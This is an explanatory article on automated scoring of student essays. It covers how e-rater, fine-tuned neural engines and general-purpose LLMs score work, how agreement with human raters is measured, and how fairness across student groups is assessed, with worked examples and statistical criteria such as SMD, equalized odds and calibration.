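# Fairness and consistency of automated scoring of student work across cohorts

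## How does a computer score a student's work?

Automated scoring means using a computer to score a student's writing, whether a full essay or a two-line answer on a science test. The student responds to a task, which is the question or essay topic. People have long scored this work by hand and still score much of it. These human raters follow a rubric, which describes what a response at each score level looks like. Their time is expensive, and a state that sets an essay for every tenth-grader needs many of them.

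Whether a computer's scores are fair depends partly on which students are compared. A cohort is a set of students considered together. It can be a demographic or language group, such as English learners, the students whom a school officially classes as still acquiring English. It can also be a class, a school, or one year's intake, such as this spring's tenth-graders. A system may score girls and boys by the same standard and still score one school more harshly than another, or this year's students more harshly than last year's.

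Suppose a student writes a short essay on whether a city should close its main street to cars, and a computer scores it on a scale from 1 to 6.

> I think our city should close the main street to cars. When there is no cars, people can walk and the air is more clean. My uncle has a shop there and he says more people would come in. So the city should try it.

It has 45 words, a clear position, one grammatical error ("there is no cars") and one piece of evidence, the uncle's shop.

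### A feature-based engine

A scoring engine is a system that developers train on human-scored responses to score a particular task or test. Older engines turn an essay into a list of numbers, called features, then multiply each by a weight and add the results. A well-documented example is e-rater, which the American testing organisation ETS has used since 1999. *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2* (Attali and Burstein, 2006) describes a version with ten features. Four are error rates (grammar, usage, mechanics, style), two cover organisation and development, two cover vocabulary level and word length, and two compare the essay's words with those of earlier essays on the same task.

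For the grammar feature, the software adds one to the number of errors, divides by the number of words and takes the logarithm. The car essay's rate before the logarithm is (1 + 1)/45, or 0.044. The software adds one because many essays contain no errors of a given type, and zero has no logarithm. This also makes a long flawless essay look cleaner than a short one, since a flawless 450-word essay gets a rate of 0.002 and a flawless 45-word essay gets 0.022. For organisation, the software labels the parts of the essay (thesis, main point, support, conclusion) and measures how far they fall short of a standard five-paragraph essay, which has three supported main points compared with the car essay's one.

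The engine then puts every feature on a common scale and combines them:

$$\text{score} = a + b\,(w_1 z_1 + w_2 z_2 + \dots + w_{10} z_{10})$$

Here each $z$ is a feature's distance from its average in the training essays, in standard deviations, and each $w$ is its weight. Developers usually find the weights by regression, which picks the weights that best predict the human scores, although e-rater V.2 also lets experts set them. The constants $a$ and $b$ give the machine scores the same average and spread as one human rater's. The vocabulary comparison also uses human scores. It groups the training essays by score, then measures whether the new essay's words are more like those in essays scored 2 or those scored 5. The car essay might score 1.8, which rounds to 2.

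In the programmes that Attali and Burstein analysed, organisation and development had the most weight, while the two task-specific vocabulary features together made up only 15% of the weight on average. The formula does not measure whether the uncle's shop is a good argument.

### A fine-tuned neural engine

With a neural engine, nobody chooses the features. Developers start from a language model already trained on a large body of text to predict missing or following words. Ormerod and Kehat (2025), who work at Cambium Assessment, a company that scores state tests, describe the usual procedure in *Long Context Automated Essay Scoring with Language Models*. Developers remove the model's last layer, which predicts words, and attach a new one with an output for each possible score. The new layer starts with random values.

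The whole model is then trained on essays that people have scored. It takes in each essay as a string of tokens (words and pieces of words) and produces a probability for each of the six scores. An algorithm then adjusts the model's millions of internal weights to make the human score more probable. Ormerod and Kehat used a pool of 17,307 human-scored essays, holding back a tenth of them to decide when to stop training. The trained model would then take the text of the car essay and produce six probabilities, and the essay would receive the most probable score.

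Such an engine learns the difference between a 2 and a 5 entirely from human scores. Many of these models also accept only 512 tokens, so the software cuts off the rest of a longer essay. Ormerod and Kehat point out that this makes it hard to argue that the engine is scoring organisation.

### A general-purpose language model

A general-purpose large language model (LLM), such as GPT or Claude, can score an essay without any training on the task. It receives a prompt containing instructions, the rubric and the essay. In *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, Rangel and Davalos (2026) gave 22 models the same prompt. They told each model to act as an "expert essay rater", use only the rubric, and give a whole-number score from 1 to 6 with a one-sentence rationale. For the car essay, a model might give a 2 and comment that the position is clear but thinly supported.

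In this set-up, the user does not fit a model to human scores. The user can add scored example essays to the prompt or adjust the output to match local marks. Otherwise, human scores are used only if someone later checks the results against them.

### Measuring agreement with human raters

The usual check is quadratic weighted kappa (QWK). It compares the disagreement between two sets of scores with the disagreement that chance would produce:

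$$\text{QWK} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{actual}}}{D_{\text{chance}}}$$

$$D_{\text{actual}} = \sum_{n=1}^{N} (h_n - m_n)^2 \qquad D_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{p=1}^{N} (h_n - m_p)^2$$

Each of the $N$ essays has a human score $h_n$ and a machine score $m_n$. $D_{\text{actual}}$ is the sum of the squared differences between the two scores. $D_{\text{chance}}$ compares every human score with every machine score, regardless of essay, to give the total expected if the machine's scores were shuffled randomly among the essays. Because the differences are squared, a two-point difference counts four times as much as a one-point difference. A QWK of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The following example uses eight invented essays and two invented machines.

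| Essay | Human | Machine A | Squared difference | Machine B | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| 6 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 7 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| 8 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Total | | | 4 | | 8 |
| Total expected by chance | | | 16 | | 32 |
| QWK | | | 0.75 | | 0.75 |

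QWK is 1 − 4/16 for Machine A and 1 − 8/32 for Machine B, so both get 0.75. But Machine A pulls the scores of weak and strong essays towards the middle, while Machine B adds a point to every essay. Subtracting one point from every score would correct Machine B's errors, but no constant adjustment would correct Machine A's. For this reason, Rangel and Davalos object to studies that report a single coefficient. QWK also doesn't take into account who wrote each essay. If essays 6 and 8, the two that Machine A marked down, both came from English learners, its QWK would still be 0.75. Comparing groups requires other measures, such as the standardized mean difference.

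On real essays, older kinds of scoring system have achieved higher accuracy than the newest kind, large language models (LLMs). Much of the recent work uses ASAP 2.0, a public collection of essays by American students in grades 6 to 10, on which two human raters agree with a QWK of 0.745. Ormerod and Kehat's neural engines reached 0.78 to 0.80. *Empirical Comparison of Encoder-Based Language Models and Feature-Based Supervised Machine Learning Approaches* (Wang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.790 for its best single neural engine and 0.822 for a combination of models built on hand-designed features. Rangel and Davalos tested 18 open-weight LLMs, the kind a school can run on its own machines, and got values from 0.268 to 0.604, all below the 0.70 they treat as the minimum for operational use. The best commercial model, Claude Fable 5.1, reached 0.748, but on only 50 essays, with a confidence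 interval from 0.588 to 0.853.

A scoring engine can agree with human raters better than they agree with each other, probably because of how developers prepare the training data. *Automated essay scoring using efficient transformer-based language models* (2021) explains that two raters commonly score each training essay and someone settles their disagreements. The settled scores are more consistent than either rater's own, so they are easier to predict.

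Essay length alone can also produce good agreement with human scores. Rangel and Davalos fitted a formula based only on length to 100 human-scored essays, and its agreement on the remaining essays was 0.688, higher than that of any of the open-weight LLMs. Adding the average score of the three best LLMs raised it to 0.758. In one run the combined formula was −6.91 + 0.57 × (average LLM score) + 1.39 × (natural logarithm of the word count), with 1.83 as the boundary between a 1 and a 2. Under that formula the car essay would get a 1 even if all three LLMs had given it a 6. The example is a bit unfair because the essays in ASAP 2.0 have at least 150 words, but it shows how heavily the formula depends on length. Rangel and Davalos advise against using length as a scoring feature for consequential decisions.

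### From Project Essay Grade to LLMs

The American psychologist Ellis Page started the field in the mid-1960s with Project Essay Grade, which *Automatic Text Scoring Using Neural Networks* (2016) describes as a linear regression on text features that stood in for writing quality. Page later called these features "proxes" and the qualities they stood for "trins". Commercial systems such as e-rater followed in the 1990s. In 2012 the Hewlett Foundation sponsored a public contest, the Automated Student Assessment Prize, and its essays became the standard test set. Taghipour and Ng's 2016 neural engine reached a kappa of 0.76 on about 13,000 of them, according to *Automated Essay Scoring Using Transformer Models* (2021). Engines built on pretrained language models arrived around 2019, followed by LLMs. Early results from LLMs were poor. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*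 (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 experiment in which a GPT model scored essays by learners of English with a quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) of only 0.39.

Automated scoring is now routine in American state exams. Ohio completed its move to machine scoring for all state tests in spring 2018, according to the Ohio Department of Education's *Machine Scoring Questions and Answers* (2026). The Austin Chronicle's *Making the Grade* reports that engines have graded most essays on Texas's STAAR exams since December 2023, with human raters rescoring some. ETS uses its e-rater engine alongside human raters on the GRE and TOEFL, admissions tests for graduate school and for non-native speakers of English, and its *e-rater® Scoring Engine* page lists classroom and practice products that also use it. LLMs are being used less formally. Corsi and colleagues describe university staff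 who prompt general-purpose models directly to mark student work.

### Where unequal treatment can enter

The make-up of the training data may affect how well an engine scores each cohort. Ormerod and Kehat's training pool had 9,563 essays from grade 10, 2,094 from grade 6 and 1,648 from grade 8. Their best engine had an overall QWK of 0.798, but 0.811 in grade 10, 0.698 in grade 6 and 0.658 in grade 8. The gap may be due to the smaller number of essays from younger students, or their scores may bunch together more closely, which lowers QWK even when the errors are no larger. LLMs used without a training set can also perform unevenly across cohorts. Corsi and colleagues had three leading LLMs mark psychology assignments from three British universities. The highest QWK was 0.616 at Cambridge, 0.420 at Nottingham and 0.345 at Manchester Metropolitan, and no model or prompt was best at all three.

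Ben-Simon and Bennett, in *Toward More Substantively Meaningful Automated Essay Scoring*, observe that regression finds the weights that best predict the scores of the particular readers who marked the training essays, so the engine reproduces those readers' habits. Plasencia-Calaña (2025), in *Operationalizing Automated Essay Scoring*, tried predicting human scores from students' demographic attributes alone, without the essays. Agreement with the actual scores (QWK) stayed below 0.4 on 13 of 15 tasks but reached 0.81 on one. That high figure could reflect biased raters, real differences in the writing, or both, and an engine trained on those scores could pick up the pattern in any of these cases.

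Fairness also depends on which features the system rewards. *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (2025) notes that the language of essays differs by the writer's gender and first language. A scoring feature can therefore help or hurt a group even if it makes no reference to that group. E-rater's grammar count penalizes errors such as "There is no cars," which English learners make more often. The rubric should determine whether they lose points for these errors, but the system's weights determine how many. Corsi and colleagues found that LLMs rewarded linguistic features more strongly than human markers did. In Rangel and Davalos's sample, however, length correlated at 0.73 with human scores and only 0.42 with those of the typical LLM, so switching from human raters to an LLM would tend to help students who write little and hurt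 those who write a lot.

After launch, the Ohio Department of Education (2026) has human raters as well as the machine score the first 500 responses of each testing window, then 25% of responses throughout, and districts can ask for a rescore. This is a substantial check on overall agreement, but agreement can be high overall while one group's scores are off. Detecting that requires records of which group each student belongs to. States hold such records, but researchers mostly do not. *Unveiling the Tapestry of Automated Essay Scoring* (2024) found only two public essay collections with demographic information. Some programmes are also cutting back on human scoring, which leaves fewer essays on which anyone could notice a difference between human and machine scores. Government Technology reported in March 2026 that New Jersey has been moving away from having both a machine and a person evaluate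 each piece of writing.

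## What counts as a fair score?

Test specialists define fairness in terms of the construct, which is the knowledge and skills a test is designed to measure. Loukina, Madnani and Zechner (2019), in *The many dimensions of algorithmic fairness in educational applications*, call a test fair if differences in scores come only from differences in those skills. Anything else that shifts a group's scores, such as the screen resolution in one school, is a potential source of unfairness. According to *Educational Measurement Fifth Edition Chapter 14* (2026), the American testing profession's *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* also cover equitable treatment during the test and access to what it measures.

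By this definition, two groups can have different average scores on a fair test. Computer scientists call identical score distributions "statistical parity". Loukina and colleagues do not expect it of a scoring system, because unequal schooling and resources produce real differences in what students can do. Most criteria therefore compare the machine's scores with human scores for the same work. These criteria apply to any cohort, and ETS's *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (2021) suggests choosing groups to suit the test, such as countries, test centres or students taught in different ways.

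Here is an invented exam with essays scored from 1 to 6. The two groups are the same size, and within each group both the human and the machine scores have a standard deviation of 1.

| | Human average | Machine average |
|---|---|---|
| English learners | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| Other students | 3.1 | 3.1 |

### Comparing averages

The most common measure is the standardized mean difference (SMD), computed separately for each group $g$:

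$$\text{SMD}_g = \frac{\bar m_g - \bar h_g}{s}$$

Here $\bar m_g$ and $\bar h_g$ are the group's average machine and human scores, and $s$ is the standard deviation of the scores. The SMD is (2.6 − 2.7)/1 = −0.1 for English learners and 0 for other students.

A limit on the standardized mean difference (SMD) keeps a group's average machine score close to its average human score. The machine can still reproduce any gap between groups in the human scores, and it can still make large errors that cancel out. If it gave half the English learners a point too many and the other half a point too few, their SMD would be 0.

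Analysts compute SMD in different ways. ETS divides the mean difference by the standard deviation of all the human scores, or by a figure based on the average of the human and machine variances, and the choice rarely matters much. But ETS also uses the version in Loukina and colleagues' paper, which first converts each set of scores to distances from its own overall average. In the invented exam, the overall averages are 2.9 for human raters and 2.85 for the machine. English learners are 0.20 below the first and 0.25 below the second, so their SMD becomes about −0.05, and that of other students becomes about +0.05. This version ignores any shift that affects everyone, so a machine that scored every essay one point higher than the human raters did would get an SMD of zero for every group.

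The change in the mean score gap compares the groups directly:

$$\text{change in gap} = (\bar m_a - \bar m_b) - (\bar h_a - \bar h_b)$$

The gap between the two groups' scores is 0.4 points under human scoring and 0.5 under machine scoring, so machine scoring widens it by 0.1 points, or a quarter. This measure counts any widening or narrowing of the gap, but not the original gap or a shift common to both groups. Whether narrowing is bad depends on whether the gap under human scoring was accurate, which cannot be determined from the formula.

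### Comparing errors

Loukina and colleagues proposed three measures based on the error in each score, $m - h$. Each uses a regression to find what share of the variation in the errors is associated with group membership. The result is an $R^2$, which runs from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

$$\text{Overall score accuracy:}\quad (m-h)^2 = \alpha + \beta_g + \varepsilon$$

$$\text{Overall score difference:}\quad m-h = \alpha + \beta_g + \varepsilon$$

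$$\text{Conditional score difference:}\quad m-h = \alpha + \gamma h + \beta_g + \varepsilon$$

In each formula, $\beta_g$ is the part that depends on the group and $\varepsilon$ is what remains unexplained. To compute the conditional score difference, the analyst first fits the formula with the human score alone, then adds the group and records how much $R^2$ rises.

Computing these requires both the group averages and the correlation between machine and human scores. Suppose the correlation is 0.75 within each group, about the level of agreement between two human raters on the ASAP 2.0 essays. The errors then have a standard deviation of √(1 + 1 − 2 × 0.75), or 0.71.

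Overall score accuracy requires the errors to be equally large in every group, whatever their direction. The average squared error is 0.51 for English learners and 0.50 for other students, so the exam easily meets this standard. It would also meet the standard if the machine marked one group half a point too high and the other half a point too low, because squaring removes the sign.

Overall score difference keeps the sign of each error, so errors within a group can cancel out, as they can with SMD. The average error is −0.1 for English learners and 0 for other students, and $R^2$ is 0.005.

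The conditional score difference compares students with the same human score. With a correlation of 0.75, the average machine score for a student with human score $h$ is:

$$\text{English learners:}\quad 2.6 + 0.75\,(h - 2.7)$$

$$\text{Other students:}\quad 3.1 + 0.75\,(h - 3.1)$$

Among students to whom human raters gave a 3, the machine gives English learners an average of 2.825 and other students 3.025. This difference of 0.2 points is twice the increase in the overall gap between the groups, which is 0.4 points in the human scores and 0.5 in the machine scores. An imperfect machine pulls scores towards the middle, so the overall gap would have shrunk to 0.3 if group had not affected the machine's scoring.

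This criterion comes closest to the everyday idea that equal work should get equal marks. Its weakness is that human scores are noisy measures of the work. English learners score lower on average in this exam, so one who gets a 4 from a single rater is more likely than another student with a 4 to have had a generous rater, and a lower machine score may be right. ETS therefore suggests comparing students with the same true score, which is the average a response would get from all possible trained raters. If two raters' scores correlate at 0.75 within each group of the invented exam, the difference between students with equal true scores is 0.1. Half of the difference between students with equal human scores came from noise in those scores.

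### Adding a pass mark

Many exams use a score to decide whether a student passes. Suppose the pass mark is 3, and scores are unrounded and normally distributed. The table also shows a stricter pass mark of 4.

| Pass mark | Group | Pass rate, human scores | Pass rate, machine scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | English learners | 38.2% | 34.5% |
| 3 | Other students | 54.0% | 54.0% |
| 4 | English learners | 9.7% | 8.1% |
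| 4 | Other students | 18.4% | 18.4% |

Even a tenth of a point cuts the number of English learners who pass by about a tenth at the lower passing mark and a sixth at the higher one.

Equalized odds is a criterion from machine learning that deals with decisions of this kind. For a pass mark $c$, it requires two rates to be the same in groups $a$ and $b$:

$$P(m \ge c \mid h \ge c,\, a) = P(m \ge c \mid h \ge c,\, b)$$

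$$P(m \ge c \mid h < c,\, a) = P(m \ge c \mid h < c,\, b)$$

The first line covers students whose human scores are high enough to pass, and the second covers those whose scores are not. Equal opportunity is a looser criterion that requires only the first line. Equalized odds allows the two groups to have different pass rates. It also allows mistakes, as long as they occur at the same rates in both groups.

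The invented exam falls far short of this standard. At a pass mark of 3, the machine passes 67% of the English learners whom human raters passed, compared with 79% of other students. It also passes 15% of the English learners whom human raters failed, compared with 25% of other students. Some of the difference would remain even with equal treatment. Because English learners whom human raters passed tend to be closer to the pass mark, a machine that took no account of group would still pass 76% of them, compared with 79% of other students.

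For exams that report a score rather than a pass, Plasencia-Calaña applies equalized odds to each score category separately, comparing a 4, for example, with every other score. This ignores the order of the scores, so a 4 that the machine scores as a 3 counts the same as one it scores as a 1. An alternative is to treat each boundary between scores as a pass mark (2 or more, 3 or more, and so on). A six-point scale has five boundaries, each with two rates to compare, so every pair of groups requires ten comparisons.

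Calibration starts from the machine's score instead of the human one:

$$E(h \mid m,\, a) = E(h \mid m,\, b)$$

Students with the same machine score should have the same average human score, whatever their group. Loukina and colleagues call this an important dimension of fairness but left it for later work. It matters to a school or college that sees only the machine's score and needs a 3 to mean the same for everyone. A machine can meet this standard and still give lower scores to one group's good work, as long as each machine score corresponds to the same average human score in every group.

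In the invented exam, English learners with a machine score of 3 have an average human score of 3.0, and other students with the same machine score average 3.025. So the engine is almost perfectly calibrated, even though it marks English learners 0.2 points lower than other students with the same human score. Fairness criteria that sound alike can conflict in this way.

### Criteria that do not take the human score as correct

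Every measure so far uses the human score as the right answer. If raters mark a group down and the system copies their scores exactly, it will still pass every test above.

Differential item functioning is an older idea from educational testing that can catch some of these cases. It asks whether students of equal overall proficiency get different scores on one task because of their group:

$$E(x \mid \theta,\, a) = E(x \mid \theta,\, b)$$

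Here $x$ is the score on the task, from a human or a machine, and $\theta$ is the student's proficiency, usually estimated from the whole test. Kwako, Wan and colleagues (2023) applied the method to an English speaking test, checking the human scores and a neural model's scores for differences by gender and first language. Checking both shows whether the model added to a difference the raters had already introduced.

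This criterion allows a gap between groups on the test as a whole, so it misses bias that affects every task equally. Such bias lowers the estimate of proficiency too. The criterion can also flag bias where there is none. Suppose an exam is mostly multiple-choice with one essay. English learners may do worse on the essay than their overall proficiency predicts because writing in English is harder for them, but that is a skill a writing test should measure.

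Counterfactual fairness, in the form that researchers can test most easily, keeps the work the same and changes only what the system is told about the student:

$$m(\text{text},\, a) = m(\text{text},\, b)$$

A tester could give an LLM two copies of the essay about closing the main street, one with a note that the writer is an English learner and one with a note that the writer is a native speaker. The two scores should match. An LLM may score identical inputs differently, so the tester needs many essays or repeated runs to separate the effect of the note from chance.

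A system fails this test only if it uses a stated identity. A scoring engine that receives only the text therefore passes automatically, however harshly it penalizes features that are more common in one group's writing, such as the "there is no cars" in that essay. A more demanding version compares the student's score with the one the same student would have received after growing up in the other group, which would have changed the essay itself. Nobody can observe the changed essay, so the result depends on assumptions about how background affects writing.

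### Where the usual limits come from

In 2012 Williamson, Xi and Breyer, in *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring*, set out guidelines for using machine scores alongside human ones in high-stakes tests. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, restate the thresholds as follows:

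- The machine's QWK, or its correlation with human scores, should be at least 0.70.
- Its agreement with a human rater should be less than 0.10 below the agreement between two human raters.
- The SMD should be less than 0.15.

Loukina and colleagues cite the same 2012 framework for a limit of 0.1 on each group's SMD, while ETS gives "0.10 or 0.15" for groups. These figures are consistent if the limit is 0.15 for all students combined and 0.10 for each group, but later users have not distinguished between the two limits. WestEd's *Machines Imitating Humans Scoring Systems and the Risk of Bias* gives 0.10 as an example of a limit and advises checking each student group separately.

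One argument for the 0.70 threshold is that, at that correlation, the machine's scores account for about half of the variance in the human scores (0.70² = 0.49). ETS adds that testing programmes often set 0.70 as a minimum for the reliability of human raters, and that experience with these limits suggests they have prevented serious problems. The SMD limits are less firmly justified. ETS starts from the principle that a machine should not help or hurt a group on average relative to human raters, and calls 0.10 and 0.15 "small values". It also says no single threshold is generally acceptable, because the right one depends on how people will use the scores.

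One of ETS's case studies shows how much this leaves to judgment. On two writing tasks, a racial or ethnic group had an SMD above 0.1. ETS accepted the first task, with an SMD of 0.12, because the group was small and a review of the task found no substantive fairness problem. It dropped the second, with an SMD of 0.145, from the reported scores. That group was large, the task's wording was potentially troublesome, and the effect on reported scores was substantial for many of the group's members. Both tasks would have passed under a limit of 0.15.

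The English learners in the invented exam, at −0.1, are exactly on the stricter limit, so they would not trigger a review. That seems too lenient for an exam that decides who graduates.

### Why 0.1 is not always 0.1

Some researchers also apply the 0.1 limit to $R^2$, as *Fairness in Automated Essay Scoring* (Schaller, Ding and colleagues, 2024) does for a set of German school essays. This is a mistake because SMD measures a distance, while $R^2$ is a share of variance and so depends on the square of a distance.

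Let $d$ be the difference between two groups' average errors, in standard deviations of the error within a group, and let $p$ be the first group's share of the students. The variance between the groups is then $p(1-p)d^2$, and the variance within them is 1. So:

$$R^2 = \frac{p(1-p)\,d^2}{1 + p(1-p)\,d^2}$$

With two groups of equal size, $p(1-p)$ is 1/4, and the formula becomes $d^2/(4 + d^2)$. A difference of 0.1 standard deviations gives an $R^2$ of 0.0025, and an $R^2$ of 0.1 requires a difference of about 0.67 standard deviations.

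In the invented exam, that difference would be 0.47 points on the six-point scale. The machine could lower the English learners' average from 2.7 to about 2.23, cutting their pass rate at a mark of 3 from 38% to 22%, before exceeding an $R^2$ limit of 0.1. The limit protects small groups even less. If English learners made up 5% of the students, the difference would have to reach 1.5 standard deviations of the error to exceed it.

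The same thing happens with real scores. Loukina and colleagues tested an engine for a spoken English exam on equal numbers of speakers of six native languages. Native language explained 1.7% of the variance in the error, and added 6.2% after they controlled for the human score. Both figures are below an $R^2$ limit of 0.1 (10%). But Japanese speakers had an SMD of −0.26, and at the same human score the engine gave them about a third of a point less than Spanish speakers on a 1-to-4 scale. Loukina and colleagues tested whether the effect of native language was statistically significant, rather than applying the 0.1 limit, and concluded that the engine had a small but significant bias.

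Almost every engine will therefore pass in studies that apply the SMD limit to $R^2$. Readers can still convert $R^2$ back into a difference or, better, look for the average error in each group.

### Testing small groups

Even with the right scale, a small sample can make a fair engine look biased or a biased one look fair. With errors like those in the invented exam, the standard error of a group's SMD is about $0.71/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of students in the group. For 50 students, the standard error is about 0.1, so an observed SMD of −0.1 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.3 to 0.1.

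If the engine were perfectly fair to those 50 students, their SMD would still fall outside ±0.1 about 32% of the time. With 200 students this drops to about 5%. But an audit usually checks many groups, and with ten groups of 200 the chance of at least one false alarm is about 37%.

Requiring a statistically significant result reduces false alarms but hides real problems. If the engine really marked a group down by 0.1, a standard test on 50 students would miss it about five times in six. Finding "no significant bias" for a small group is therefore weak evidence of fairness unless the confidence interval is narrow. Narrowing it to ±0.05 would take about 770 students.

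ETS advises computing confidence intervals for small groups and stating the minimum sample size in advance. Angelina Wang's (2026) statistics primer for fairness audits recommends reporting each group's size and computing an interval for the gap itself, rather than checking whether the two groups' separate intervals overlap. If the invented exam had 400 students in each group, the intervals for the average error would be −0.17 to −0.03 for English learners and −0.07 to 0.07 for the others. These intervals overlap, but the interval for the gap is 0.002 to 0.198, which excludes zero.

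A newer option is *An Empirical Bayesian Approach for Testing the Fairness of Automated Scoring* (2025), published online in December 2025, which reports that its method copes better with small samples than traditional tests do. Empirical Bayesian methods in general use the results for all groups to improve the estimate for each one. In a simple version, where the average bias across groups is zero, the estimate is:

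$$\text{estimated bias} = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2/n} \times \text{observed bias}$$

Here $\tau$ is how much the true bias varies between groups, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the errors within a group. If $\tau$ is 0.1, an observed bias of −0.1 shrinks to −0.05 for a group of 50 students but only to −0.095 for a group of 1,000. The December 2025 method also uses loss functions, which assign a penalty to each kind of wrong decision. A testing programme could penalise missing a real bias five times as heavily as a false alarm.

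Shrinking the estimates makes sense when groups resemble each other. It is riskier for a small group that the engine scores unusually badly, such as speakers of a language that hardly appears in the training essays. The formula pulls that group's result towards everyone else's because there is so little data on it. A high penalty for missed bias can offset this, but someone has to set the penalty, and that decision then matters as much as the choice between 0.10 and 0.15.

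## Why can a system pass one fairness test and fail another?

Fairness tests compare different sets of students. The standardized mean difference (SMD) compares whole groups, the conditional score difference compares students with the same human score, and calibration compares students with the same machine score. When one group writes better than another on average, a system can pass one test and fail another even if nobody has treated either group unfairly.

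In a new hypothetical exam, the true quality of every essay is known. Quality averages 2.6 among English learners and 3.2 among other students, with a variance of 1 within each group, and the groups are the same size. A human rater and a machine score each essay independently. Both make random errors that average zero in each group and have a variance of 0.25, so a typical error is about half a point.

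### Random error in human scores

In this example, the machine is unbiased in the sense that its average score matches the human rater's for each group. Each group's SMD is therefore zero, and the gap between the groups' mean scores is 0.6 points for both the machine and the human rater.

The conditional score difference gives another answer. Human scores have a variance of 1.25 within each group, of which 1 comes from real differences in quality. On average, then, 80% of a student's distance from the group average is real and the rest is luck. For students with a human score of 3, average true quality is:

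$$\text{Other students:}\quad 3.2 + 0.8\,(3 - 3.2) = 3.04$$

$$\text{English learners:}\quad 2.6 + 0.8\,(3 - 2.6) = 2.92$$

The machine's own errors cancel out, so these are also its average scores. It appears to score English learners 0.12 points too low. This false gap equals the true gap multiplied by the share of variance in human scores that is error (0.6 × 0.2), so less reliable raters make a fair machine look less fair.

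A second human rater would show the same 0.12 gap when compared with the first. If some responses have two human scores, auditors can measure the gap between the raters and check whether the machine's gap is larger.

### Correcting for rater error

Ordinary regression reproduces the false gap. It estimates the slope, or how much the machine score rises with each extra point of human score, and noise in the human scores lowers this slope to 1/1.25, or 0.8. The 0.6-point gap in human averages therefore accounts for only 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 points of the gap in machine scores, and the regression attributes the other 0.12 to group membership.

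Errors-in-variables regression corrects for noise in the human scores before estimating the group effect. The error variance is half the average squared difference between two raters' scores for the same responses, which is 0.25 here. Subtracting it from the variance of the human scores restores the slope to 1/(1.25 − 0.25), or 1. The group effect becomes 0.6 − 1 × 0.6, which is zero.

Analysts can also fit a structural equation model, which treats true quality as an unobserved quantity behind both the human and machine scores. For each group, they estimate the line that links true quality to the machine score and the scatter around it, then test whether both match across groups. This can detect machine scores that are noisier for one group, but it relies more heavily on assumptions about how the scores are distributed. Johnson, Liu and McCaffrey (2022), in *Psychometric Methods to Evaluate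 Measurement and Algorithmic Bias in Automated Scoring*, combine the human and machine scores into a single statistic that captures their joint information about true quality. Comparing groups at the same value of that statistic removes the unknown true quality from the comparison.

All these corrections assume that rater error is random, so they don't remove consistent bias against a group. They also need double-scored responses, and Measurement Inc.'s *The Quest for Consistency* reports that commonly only some responses get a second reading. If a tenth did, a group of 200 students would supply about 20 pairs of scores, too few to estimate the raters' random error for that group precisely.

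### Shrinkage towards the mean

A developer who trains an engine to minimise squared error will not get the unbiased machine described above. Some of the essays that look like a 5 to that machine are really 4s that got lucky, so the guess with the smallest expected error is a bit below 5. For an essay that looks like a 1, it is a bit above. In this exam, the engine does best by keeping about 0.8 of each score's distance from the overall mean of 2.9:

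$$\text{new score} = 2.9 + 0.8\,(\text{old score} - 2.9)$$

The group averages become 3.14 and 2.66, so the true gap of 0.6 shrinks by a fifth, to 0.48. The standardized mean differences (SMDs), about −0.05 and 0.05, are still within the usual limit of 0.1.

The engine gives English learners the same average score as other students with equally good essays. An essay that deserves a 5 gets 4.58 on average, whether or not an English learner wrote it. English learners gain on average as a group because more of them write essays that deserve less than 2.9, which the engine tends to score too high.

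Developers can rescale the scores to match the spread of the human scores, as the constants in e-rater's formula do. That restores the full gap only if the engine is as accurate as a human rater. If the engine's error variance were 0.75 instead of 0.25, the gap would be only 0.51 after rescaling.

An engine can reduce its squared error a little further by pulling each score towards the average of the student's own group. It doesn't need a record of the group if it can infer the group from the writing. The table compares the results.

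| Machine | Average squared error | Gap between group averages | Gap in machine scores at equal true quality | Gap in true quality at equal machine scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shrinkage | 0.250 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Shrinks towards the overall mean | 0.204 | 0.48 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Shrinks towards each group's mean | 0.200 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0 |

The machine in the bottom row is the most accurate. It gets both group averages right, and its scores mean the same thing in both groups. But it gives English learners 0.12 points less than other students for equally good work. None of the three machines has a zero in both of the last two columns.

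### The impossibility results

When two groups have different base rates, an imperfect scoring system cannot be equally reliable for both and also make errors at the same rate in each. The proofs came out of a dispute about American courts, which Chouldechova (2017) describes in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*. ProPublica, a news organisation, had examined COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. It found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high-risk. The developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Both findings were correct. COMPAS could not meet both standards because its predictions were imperfect and the groups' reoffending rates differed, at 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

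Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved this for scores that are probabilities. Suppose a machine estimates each student's probability of deserving a pass, and that 60% of one group and 40% of the other deserve one. Calibration requires that, in each group, 70% of the students given a probability of 0.7 deserve to pass. Kleinberg and colleagues also set two balance conditions, which require deserving students to have the same average estimate $y$ in both groups and undeserving students to have the same average estimate $x$ in both groups.

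If the estimates are calibrated, their average in each group must equal the share who deserve to pass. So:

$$0.4x + 0.6y = 0.6 \qquad\qquad 0.6x + 0.4y = 0.4$$

The only solution is $x = 0$ and $y = 1$, which is perfect prediction. If the two groups had the same base rate, the equations would be identical and the conflict would disappear. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that a system can come close to meeting all three conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or base rates are nearly equal. Their proof also covers human decision-makers, so returning to human raters would not avoid the conflict.

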